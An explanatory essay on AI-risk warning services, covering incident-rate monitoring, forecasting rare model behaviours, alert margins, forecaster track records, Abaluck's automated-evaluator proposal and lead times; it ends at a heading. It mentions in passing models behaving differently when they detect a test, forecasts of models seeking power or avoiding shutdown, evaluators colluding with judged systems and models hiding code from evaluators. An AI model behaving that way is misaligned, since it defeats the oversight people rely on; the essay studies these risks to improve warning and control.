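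A service should therefore check whether a new release's results are surprising before pooling them with results from earlier releases. At the old rate, it would have expected 0.2 events in that first million, and the chance of two or more was under 2 per cent. The sequential test gives this a score of 2.8, which does not yet trigger an alarm, though a third event soon afterwards would. Until it is clear whether the rate has changed, the service should give the earlier releases little weight. It should do the same from the start whenever a release brings a new tool or a new kind of user. A handful of earlier releases is also too few to show how much releases can differ, so the bottom row of the table may be the right choice for several years.

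Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a more ambitious version, in which a statistical model predicts how a deployed AI system will behave and revises its estimate of the risk whenever the system's behaviour differs from the prediction. It divides the risk among the data, the hardware and the AI model to show the likely source. So far this is theory with an illustrative example. They also review a monitor from other recent work that may be nearer to use. It combines a small number of cases checked by people with many labelled by software, and raises an alarm when harm increases, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms.

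### Forecasting behaviour that has not happened yet

A test with no dangerous answers may still contain near misses, because a language model picks its words partly at random. The same question can get a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures near misses by each question's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the dangerous answer. Two questions that both got a refusal may have very different probabilities, and most of the danger comes from the few questions with the highest ones.

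Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, found that these highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of questions increases. Each time the number of questions rises tenfold, minus the natural logarithm of the highest probability is multiplied by roughly the same factor, which is 0.7 in the invented example below. A smaller result means greater danger. The service measures the first two rows in a test of 1,000 questions and calculates the others.

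| Question | Minus the logarithm | Chance of a dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worst in 100 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Worst in 1,000 | 7 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Worst in 10,000 (forecast) | 4.9 | 1 in 130 |
| Worst in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.4 | 1 in 31 |

The regularity comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. They convert each probability p into the score −log(−log p), plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, fit a straight line, and extend it.

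The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with 100,000 computer-written questions for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the worst question among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions instead of the ten worst. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, but in another experiment they grew as the forecasts reached further ahead.

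In most of these experiments, the researchers counted only one exact sentence as a dangerous answer, because a computer can calculate its probability without generating thousands of answers. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions and looked for a telltale keyword. The method correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the worst question would get a dangerous answer more often than not. The researchers also gave a model 100,000 different sets of instructions and forecast how readily it would choose to seek power or avoid being switched off. Those forecasts were fairly accurate too, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and its answers may not match what it would do as an agent.

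The total risk depends on all the questions users ask, not only the worst one. If 100,000 questions each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous answer, no single question looks alarming, but the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63 per cent. The same method can estimate this total risk.

The method would let a warning service publish a forecast on the day of each release. The forecast depends on the test questions resembling what people will ask, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ. Their hypothetical attackers also did not learn from failed attempts, although real attackers do. The experiments extended the line at most a thousandfold, while forecasting from 1,000 questions to a billion would extend a line fitted to ten points a millionfold. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold over that range, but nobody has tested it.

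The paper also suggests applying the method after release. As real conversations came in, the service could track how the highest elicitation probability rises and estimate how much longer the model could be used at low risk. This would reduce the problem of unrepresentative questions, and the developer could do it without showing anyone the conversations.

### How far below the danger level should the alarm be?

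Most capability tests happen at intervals, and a model can become dangerous between two of them. An alert threshold therefore has to be below the dangerous level. How far below depends on how fast the capability grows and how often it is tested.

Suppose a capability doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace of the time horizons that METR measures. In the three months between tests, it grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7. A model that scores just under the threshold today could be 1.7 times as capable by the next test, so the threshold should be at most 1 ÷ 1.7, or 59 per cent, of the danger level.

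| Time between tests | Growth in between | Highest safe threshold, as a share of the danger level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 84% |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 59% |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 35% |
| 12 months | 8 times | 13% |

This leaves no time to respond. If the developer needs a month to build better safeguards, the capability has four months to grow before they are ready, and the threshold drops to half of the danger level. If the test might also understate the capability by a factor of 1.5, the threshold drops to a third. With annual tests, the threshold would be so low that most current models would probably exceed it already, and the alert would always be on. Testing more often is a better remedy than lowering the threshold.

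A smooth doubling trend averages out the jumps in capability that occur when a new model or tool arrives. A service should therefore test at each significant release as well as on a regular schedule, and should base its margin on the largest jump it has seen.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) recommend such safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. They assessed the published policies in which 12 companies explain when they will add safeguards or stop. All 12 scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without specifying anything to measure. The calculation above needs a numerical danger level, and even a rough one, open to correction, would be an improvement.

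### When the test runs out

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. To estimate it, METR gives the model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve is well defined if the model completes nearly all of the short tasks and hardly any of the long ones. If the model also completes most of the long tasks, it would start to fail only on tasks longer than those tested, and the estimate depends on a few results from the longest tasks.

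In spring 2026, METR estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 16 hours or more, and cautioned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Suppose only five tasks take more than 16 hours and a model completes four. Its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from 28 to 99 per cent. A better model might complete all five, but one extra success would be almost no evidence that it was better.

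A test cannot detect when a model crosses an alert threshold beyond the test's range. If the danger level were 40 hours and the capability doubled every four months, quarterly tests would need an alert threshold of about 24 hours, which a test that stops at 16 could not measure. When a model reaches that limit, the service should report "at least 16 hours" and treat the threshold as possibly crossed until someone has a longer test. The service can also predict when models will reach the limit. If the best model is at eight hours, testers have four months to write harder tasks. They should probably start earlier, because a skilled person needs about 30 hours just to try out a 30-hour task.

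Tests can also mislead even within the range they cover, because they differ from real use. The International AI Safety Report found that models are getting better at telling tests from real use. Ziosi and colleagues add that a frontier model's abilities depend on its context, the wording of the request, its tools and the other systems it works with. A test of the model alone may therefore miss an ability that appears once a customer connects the model to a company's email.

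Replaying questions from real conversations through the new model before its release can improve the match between tests and real use. Jones and colleagues recommend building tests from past use or from a small trial with real users. But replayed questions come from people who knew the old model's limits, so they leave out requests that people will make only once a model gains a new ability, such as running a laboratory robot.

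The service can also correct for the usual error in its tests. If tests predicted 10 incidents per million sessions for each of the last five releases and real use produced about 30, it should multiply the next prediction by three. This works only while the ratio stays the same, so the service should repeat the comparison in the first days of every rollout. A sudden change in the ratio would be a warning sign, possibly of a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

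### What each release should bring with it

None of these methods works unless the service knows which system an event came from and how many people were using that system. Developers have this information, and a service should ask for it with every release.

| Data | What to record | Why the service needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | A unique label, the date, and what changed, even if the public name stays the same | To match each incident to the system that caused it |
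| Tools | Every tool and permission, and the share of sessions that use each | To find risky combinations, as with the two vaccines |
| Safeguards | Which filters and monitors are on, what share of events they catch, and who can use the model without them | To judge whether a record without events is good news or a gap in the monitoring |
| Exposure | Conversations and agent-hours per day, by tool and type of customer | To turn counts into rates and calculate expected events |
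| Rollout stage | Internal use, selected customers or everyone, with dates and the share of users | To see how fast exposure will grow and whether there is still time to stop |

The record should also include the test results, with a note of any test that the model has outgrown.

A developer that changes its system every few days would produce dozens of releases with almost no data on each. The service can handle this by grouping releases. Dai and colleagues' method allows one report to belong to several groups, so the same incident could count towards a model family, a version and a tool. A fault in a newly changed filter would show up in the smallest group, while a fault in the underlying model would show up in the largest.

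The record should also include changes to the safety rules. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily distinguish this from a reasonable update without a log of the changes. A warning service should also log changes to its own thresholds. If it raises one after a run of false alarms, a later reader needs to know when, or the drop in alarms will look like a drop in risk.

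American state laws on incident reporting require a date and a short description, but not usage figures, which developers may regard as commercial secrets. Daily totals rounded to two significant digits would reveal less to competitors and still be accurate enough for every calculation in this section.

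## How accurate are forecasts of AI danger?

There is a fair amount of evidence on how well forecasters predict AI progress, but hardly any on how well they predict the harm AI does. A service could use usage figures for each release to work out how often AI agents steal passwords, but it couldn't work out the chance of a catastrophe that way, because none has happened. Somebody would have to judge the odds, and the service would need to know how far to trust that judgement before anyone suspended a model because of it.

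### Scoring a forecaster

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she puts at 30 per cent happen about 30 per cent of the time. *How Do You Grade a Forecast?*, a guide that uses football matches, gives the example of a betting market in which teams given about a 73 per cent chance of winning won about 73 per cent of the time.

Well-calibrated forecasts can still be useless. Suppose Anna and Ben each forecast which of ten AI products will suffer a serious break-in this year, and five of them do. Anna gave every product a 50 per cent chance. Ben gave five products an 80 per cent chance, and four of those suffered a break-in. He gave the other five a 20 per cent chance, and one of those did. Both were perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts would help anyone decide which product to disconnect.

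The Brier score measures this difference. It is the average of (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Anna scores 0.25. Eight of Ben's forecasts were off by 0.2 and two by 0.8, so he scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16.

For an event that happens once in a thousand years, Anna forecasts a probability of 0.1 per cent a year, which is right, and Ben forecasts 1 per cent, which is ten times too high. If the event doesn't happen that year, Anna scores 0.000001 and Ben scores 0.0001. The gap between their scores is about 900 times smaller than in the first example, and any leaderboard would round it away.

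Checking calibration does little to show which of two forecasters is right about a rare event. Suppose Anna puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent a year and Ben puts it at 1 per cent. Fifty years without a catastrophe would have a 95 per cent chance of happening if Anna is right and a 61 per cent chance if Ben is. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 such years to rule out Ben's figure. Some scoring rules penalise a missed catastrophe more heavily, but they also need a few catastrophes before they can distinguish the forecasters. Anna could instead make a thousand 0.1 per cent forecasts about unrelated events and see whether about one came true. But AI catastrophes share many of their causes, so a thousand forecasts about them would be closer to a single forecast than to a thousand independent ones.

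### What forecasters expected of AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subject. Others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes. On AI, the participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

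| Outcome by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best AI score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people overestimated progress in green technology, so they didn't simply underestimate all new technology. In 2024 machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two crude formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't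 beat the trend formula either.

Four missed forecasts on AI may be weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem, but forecasting specialists disagree, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Some argue that AI's abilities rise together, so the failures since 2022 are one correlated failure and may not recur. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly, works badly for AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* gives the second view some support. It found that forecasters in that earlier contest had also underestimated test scores, while overestimating computing power and the number of publications.

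A more recent surprise came from mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In summer 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one that year. In November, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis, while working with Claude. Days later, Zvi treated the proof as fact in *AI #196* and reported that Anthropic had cut the computer-checkable version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof stands, an event given a 5 per cent chance happened within months. A single case proves little, since one in twenty such events should happen, but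 it continues the pattern.

### Forecasts of risk

AI's progress on tests is easier to forecast than the effects of that progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey of 421 people taken around the start of that year. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that this would end extremely badly.

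| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, professional hacking exercises | 62% | 82% |
| Will OpenAI raise its cybersecurity risk level from low to medium? | 60% likely | Yes |
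| Will it raise the level for model autonomy from low to medium? | 65% likely | Yes |
| Will it raise the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high? | 30% likely | Yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact, and the least accurate was on hacking. The Brier score for the three risk levels was 0.26, about what a forecaster would get by answering 50 per cent each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone, though. In explaining their forecasts, many people doubted that AI could give beginners meaningful help with a biological or chemical weapon. Some also thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

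Biosecurity experts were also surprised by how quickly AI progressed. In a study published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, most of the 46 experts had expected AI to cross one critical threshold only in 2030 or later, but it had already done so early in 2025. The experts and 22 top forecasters also judged that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. That estimate has not been tested against an outcome and may never be.

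The experts underestimated the technology, but they may not be underestimating the danger by as much. OpenAI bases its risk levels on what it thinks its models can do, not on whether anyone has come to harm. A model may gain an ability five years earlier than forecast while the people who would misuse it still lack materials, patience or a motive. Published scores for forecasts of AI-enabled harm seem to be very scarce, so nobody can yet compare their accuracy with that of capability forecasts.

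### Sentinel and other standing groups

A tournament every few years is too slow for a warning service, but a few groups forecast continually. *Sentinel Minutes* (Sempere, Kapur and colleagues, 2026) describes Sentinel as a foresight and emergency response team for large catastrophes, especially speculative ones. Sentinel parses millions of news items a week, and its forecasters discuss the most worrying ones. Reletter's *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* lists four writers and 108 issues for the resulting free weekly newsletter.

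Some of Sentinel's forecasts are precise enough to score. In June 2026, for example, its forecasters gave a 19 per cent chance (range 7 to 35) that Israeli military action would cause at least 10,000 deaths in Gaza and Lebanon by 1 September. The coloured squares on the newsletter's headlines are harder to check. One reader asked whether there was a key to the colours, and a reader also asked for regular calibration figures. Sentinel does not seem to have published a scored record of its forecasts.

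A forecasting service could build a track record fairly soon. Three clear forecasts a week would make about 150 a year. If the group gave 30 of them a 20 per cent chance and was well calibrated, about six of those events would happen, though anything from two to ten would be unremarkable. The test would be loose after one year but decent after five. The record would cover wars and outbreaks much better than AI catastrophes, but readers would at least learn how often events happen when the group gives them a 20 per cent chance.

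The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which produced the forecast about the Millennium problems, surveys AI specialists, superforecasters and the public in waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents the eighth wave, in which the panel answered a question from the first wave again after nearly a year, so readers can see how opinions have changed. The panel tracks expert opinion about AI but has no staff watching for an attack.

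### AI forecasters against people

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, while an AI forecast from the startup FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A service that updated its odds on fifty dangers every morning would have to use AI.

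ForecastBench is one of the main tests of how good such systems are. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) explains that it draws new questions from nine sources, all about the future, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Half the questions are based on data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and similar sites. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster on the expert panel in February 2026 expected AI to beat this benchmark by 2028. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi AI's system was the leading one.

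The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, when superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench. The institute adjusts statistically for the different questions since then, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. A few months before the parity result, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the human lead on market questions at 0.039 to 0.059 in Brier scores. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer.

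On market questions, entrants receive the current market price and can simply copy it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated in August that 442 entrants had done worse than they would have by copying that price. None had clearly beaten it after he adjusted for having tested 527 entrants, though the superforecasters' median and Cassi's system came closest. Matching people on these questions may therefore mainly show that AI has learned not to depart from a good price. No busy market sets a price on an engineered epidemic, so an AI forecaster would have much less information to use when forecasting one.

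Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a more recent comparison of human and AI forecasters. In each tournament, ten of its professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines each team's forecasts and scores the teams against each other. A score of zero means a draw, and a negative score means the professionals won.

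| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two results are too close to call. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, adds that the four best individual forecasters that summer were still people. A bot team's score also depends on which bots are chosen, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In September 2026, AIs took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants, though the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI startups, describes such results as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests.

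AI is about as good as very good human forecasters at ordinary questions that resolve within a few months, but forecasting AI danger differs from this in several ways. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?") when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The specialists it consulted thought the systems were still behind superforecasters on these questions. They also said that telling a forecasting AI to assume fast AI progress doesn't work, because it will just raise all its AI-related estimates without really working out what would follow.

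Tournaments also encourage bots to avoid extreme probabilities, which is harmful when forecasting rare events. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses and about 80 outside works, found that 38 per cent of the prize-winning bots in autumn 2025 capped their forecasts at a minimum and maximum. This is sensible in a contest, where one confident mistake can wipe out a season's gains. But a bot that never goes below 1 per cent would give the same forecast for a danger with a 1 in 100 chance as for one with a 1 in 100,000 chance.

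### Abaluck's proposal

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Abaluck proposes using forecasts made by AI to trigger regulation. Many existing schemes instead respond when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability. According to *Declare and Justify* (2024), these schemes assume that if evaluators can't get a model to do well on the test tasks, it probably lacks the dangerous ability. Abaluck worries that a test may measure the wrong thing or come too late.

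A government agency, or a contractor working for it, would build several AI evaluators on different frontier models. Each would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier developer. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run on computers with no outgoing connection, and only probabilities and a confidential explanation for the regulator would be released. Using models from different sources, and not telling developers which ones, should make it harder for an evaluator to collude with the system it judges.

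A machine that reads every research note would need far more access than developers have offered. Zvi noted in *AI #197* in December 2026 that OpenAI had announced at least some form of embedded evaluators, but an evaluator working on site would have much less access than such a machine.

Each evaluator would regularly estimate the probability of specific disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer carried on as planned. Abaluck wants these questions to be as exact as a contract on a betting exchange, and gives an example:

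| Part of the question | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI deploys GPT-7 with general access for programmers before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Place | Anywhere in the world |
| Role of the model | The incident would not have happened without GPT-7, or GPT-7 contributed substantially |

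Even this carefully worded question has problems. A launch in January 2028 would leave 17 months for a disaster and a launch at the end of May only 12, so the probability depends partly on the launch date. Investigators might also argue for years about whether GPT-7 "contributed substantially". And if OpenAI read an alarming forecast and added the safeguards, the condition would never be met and nobody could score the forecast, even though forecasts that prompt safeguards are the most important ones.

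When the forecast probability crossed a set level, the regulator would pause the developer's frontier work and send in human auditors. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. This is attractive because a company would know in advance what would end the pause. However, the forecasts would have to cover a rolling window, such as the next 12 months. If they ran to a fixed deadline instead, a 1 per cent risk with a year to go would fall to 0.5 per cent after six months even if the danger stayed the same, so a company could get below the threshold just by waiting.

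Abaluck leaves open what level of risk would justify a shutdown. He regards a 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a year as plainly intolerable, but accepts that a much smaller risk could be enough. He also suggests that the headline figure might be the largest of the separate risks. That could understate the total risk, since five independent risks of 1 per cent each give a combined risk of nearly 5 per cent.

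### From common events to catastrophes

Before anyone relied on the evaluators, Abaluck would test them on more common events. The tests would show whether they could predict better than outsiders when models will be released, how unreleased models will score, how much a new model speeds up the training of other models, how well it solves laboratory problems, and how often it talks people into buying something. If they did better than prediction markets and superforecasters on such questions, the regulator would have more reason to believe their forecasts of disasters, though this inference is the weakest part of the plan.

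One problem is that the tests would reward access to inside information. An evaluator that can read a developer's internal results will be very good at predicting the results the developer publishes next month. But whether somebody releases a virus depends on people outside the company, and the developer's files may contain nothing about them. The evaluator could therefore pass every test by using information that doesn't help it predict the more important event, the release of a virus.

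Small errors also multiply. Suppose a biological disaster needs five things to happen in turn: somebody attempts an attack, the model gives real help, the attacker gets the materials, the weapon works, and it spreads widely. If each has a 20 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of disaster is 1 in 3,125. An evaluator that puts each step at 30 per cent gets 1 in 412, which is nearly eight times too high. Yet saying 30 per cent instead of 20 worsens the Brier score by only 0.01 on average, half the lead that Good Judgment claimed for people over the best AI on market questions. Errors in both directions would partly cancel, but forecasts of AI progress have mostly erred in the same direction.

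The only direct evidence comes from the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of catastrophe by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, so the most accurate participants were about as worried as the others. Consulting only the best short-term forecasters would therefore not have settled the disagreement. The result doesn't show whether short-term skill carries over to long-term forecasts, because nobody knows which estimates of catastrophe were right.

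AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but forecasters have no set of similar events from which to estimate the risk of human extinction by AI. The argument is weaker for smaller disasters, because forecasters can learn something from past laboratory accidents, failed poison plots and large cyberattacks.

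A better test would therefore have evaluators forecast AI-assisted attacks that harm at least one person, then ten, then a hundred. The regulator could check whether the forecasts stayed accurate as events became rarer. Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they forecast rare model behaviours from more common ones. Forecasts of the largest attacks would still rely on extrapolation, and an epidemic may differ from a poisoning in more than scale. But if the evaluators' forecasts were already ten times too high for attacks with a hundred victims, the regulator should not trust their forecasts for attacks with a million.

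Forecasts could be useful for comparison even if their absolute values are wrong. If an evaluator's estimate rises tenfold the day after a developer gives a model a new tool, somebody should find out why. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* makes a related case for conditional forecasts, which let people set priorities without first agreeing on the absolute level of risk. A comparison can justify an investigation, but justifying a pause that costs millions of dollars a day also requires knowing the absolute level of risk.

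The regulator would also have to know how much a pause would help. Suppose the chance of an epidemic is 10 in 10,000 if GPT-7 launches and still 9 in 10,000 if it doesn't, because attackers could use a rival's model. Stopping GPT-7 would reduce the risk by a tenth. Abaluck acknowledges that forecasts comparing outcomes with and without an intervention would be more relevant to the decision, but he thinks they depend too heavily on the details of each intervention to serve as the trigger.

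### Lowering the number instead of the danger

Once a launch depends on a forecast, a company can get permission by making the model safer, which is what Abaluck wants, or by making the evaluators less worried. He proposes heavy fines, loss of the right to train or deploy models, and criminal charges for deliberate concealment, with audits to check that the evaluators see everything. He admits that it is probably impossible to stop AI models from ever hiding code from the evaluators.

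Milder ways of manipulating forecasts would be harder to punish. Engineers could discuss a frightening result aloud and write it up blandly. A company could run its research notes through the leading AI models, ask each for a forecast, and keep the wording that produced the lowest forecast. Not knowing which models the regulator uses would be a small obstacle, because there are only a few plausible candidates. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* points out that developers already have financial reasons to exaggerate their benchmark results, and that subtler manipulation is hard to catch. Developers would have far more at stake in a forecast of danger than in a benchmark result.

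Companies can also change the risk categories that forecasts depend on. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion, and the median forecaster thought this 40 per cent likely. In April OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, so the question could not be resolved. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this because of a survey, but a regulator should write its own definitions so that a company's changes don't invalidate the questions.

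A regulator could also measure how much wording sways its evaluators by giving them two accounts of the same project, one alarming and one dull, and comparing the forecasts. If the forecasts differ, the evaluators should work from raw test results and logs, which are harder to rephrase. Some validation questions should concern events the company can't influence, such as attacks that other people report.

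### Ranges, and signs without probabilities

An evaluator that announces a risk of 1 in 14,000 is therefore claiming to know more than it can. A range would be more honest and is often enough for a decision. In the earlier example of graded actions, extra monitoring was justified above a daily probability of 1 in 5 million, blocking the riskiest functions above about 1 in 410,000, and suspension above about 1 in 56,000. If the evaluators can say only that the probability is between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000, the developer should start the extra monitoring, because even the lowest estimate justifies it. Whether to block functions or suspend the model depends on where in the range the true probability lies, so more research would help with those decisions.

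A range can also be so wide that it can never be wrong. A forecaster who says "between 0 and 50 per cent" every week avoids embarrassment but gives readers little useful information. Sentinel's practice of giving a central figure with a range is a good compromise, because readers can score the central figure for accuracy and still use the range.

A service could also act on indicators instead of probabilities of catastrophe, as some proposed systems of warning levels would. It might call for tighter controls whenever a model completes a certain hacking exercise, or an agent gets past two of its three safeguards. Anyone with access can check whether this has happened, and a company can't argue that the forecaster was too pessimistic. Whoever chose two safeguards rather than one still had to judge how probable a catastrophe was, but they did so in public and in advance, with time to hear objections.

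Abaluck's complaint about this approach is fair, because an indicator can measure the wrong ability or respond too late. Forecasts could help with the delay. Forecasters in the 2025 survey predicted test scores a year ahead reasonably well, and AI forecasters can revise such predictions every day. A service could ask them how likely a model is to pass the hacking exercise within three months, and start preparing when the forecast reaches, say, 20 per cent. Each forecast could be checked within three months, so the service would soon know whether its 20 per cent forecasts came true about a fifth of the time. If they came true half the time, as the record on AI progress suggests they might, the service could start preparing at a lower figure.

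## Who acts on a warning, and is there time?

Three months' notice helps only people who can finish preparing in three months. The useful lead time is what remains of the notice after four steps have taken their share:

useful lead time = time from first sign to harm − detection − verification − decision − action

If the result is negative, the harm comes first, however accurate the forecast was.

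Suppose an intruding AI agent leaves its first trace in a hospital's logs 72 hours before it reaches the patient records. The hours might go like this:

| Step | At present | Detection twice as fast | Night manager may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Verification | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Decision by the directors or manager | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Disconnecting the system | 8 | 8 | 8 |
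| Useful lead time | 4 | 14 | 33 |

Better monitoring gains 10 hours. Letting the night manager disconnect the system without consulting the directors gains 29 hours, but the manager will sometimes disconnect it unnecessarily.

### Somalia, 2010 and 2011

The US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network and a UN food-security unit began warning of a crisis in Somalia in August 2010. In March 2011 they said that famine was possible if the spring rains failed, which they did. The UN declared a famine on 20 July 2011, eleven months after the first warnings, and most of the aid came only after that. Checchi and Robinson (2013) estimated that 258,000 more people died between October 2010 and April 2012 than in normal times, about half of them young children. According to the UN, about half of the deaths came before the declaration.

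More accurate forecasts of the 2011 famine in Somalia would probably have changed little. Bailey (2012), in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, argues that officials in donor countries had more to lose by acting early than by waiting. If they spent money on a famine that never came, they would look wasteful, while few people would blame them for waiting until they were sure. The armed group al-Shabaab also controlled much of the country's south and had banned several aid agencies. Other agencies feared prosecution under American anti-terrorism law if the group seized their food aid.

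Delivery was slow as well. In a 2009 study of ten African countries, the US Government Accountability Office found that food shipped from America took 147 days on average to arrive, compared with about 35 for food bought locally. At that pace, American food ordered on the day of the March warning would have arrived in August, after the famine had begun.

### Deciding before the warning comes

Aid agencies have since tried to decide how to respond before a crisis begins, an approach called anticipatory action. They agree which forecast will trigger a response, how much money it will release and who will do what with it. A donor sets the money aside in advance, so nobody has to ask for it when the forecast arrives.

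Bangladesh used such a plan for the floods of July 2020. Agencies would get ready when a severe flood on the Jamuna river became more than 50 per cent likely, and pay out when the national five-day forecast showed the river passing a set height. Once the forecast met the second condition, the UN's World Food Programme sent 23,434 households about $53 each by mobile phone.

Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, found that households that received these transfers were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that received nothing. Three months later they were still eating better, and they had lost fewer possessions. The money was not assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Because the main comparison is with households that received no money, it also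 doesn't show how much of the benefit came from paying early. Pople and colleagues did find small gains for families who received the money even a day sooner.

A bad trigger can block a response that is plainly necessary. Malawi had drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency, when it declared a national disaster in April 2016. More than six million people needed food, but the insurer's model estimated that only about 20,000 were affected, too few for a payout, because it assumed that farmers had planted a slower-growing maize than they had. The insurer corrected the model and paid about $8 million, but the money did not arrive until January 2017. Agreements that set a trigger should therefore let someone act when the trigger is plainly wrong.

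The night manager's permission to disconnect the hospital's system is a trigger of this kind. The manager would have less reason to hesitate if the hospital's insurer had agreed to cover a day of cancelled appointments after any official warning, even a false one. A developer could likewise decide in advance which events stop a test automatically, so that the engineer on call doesn't have to decide whether to interrupt the experiment.

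### Hugging Face, July 2026

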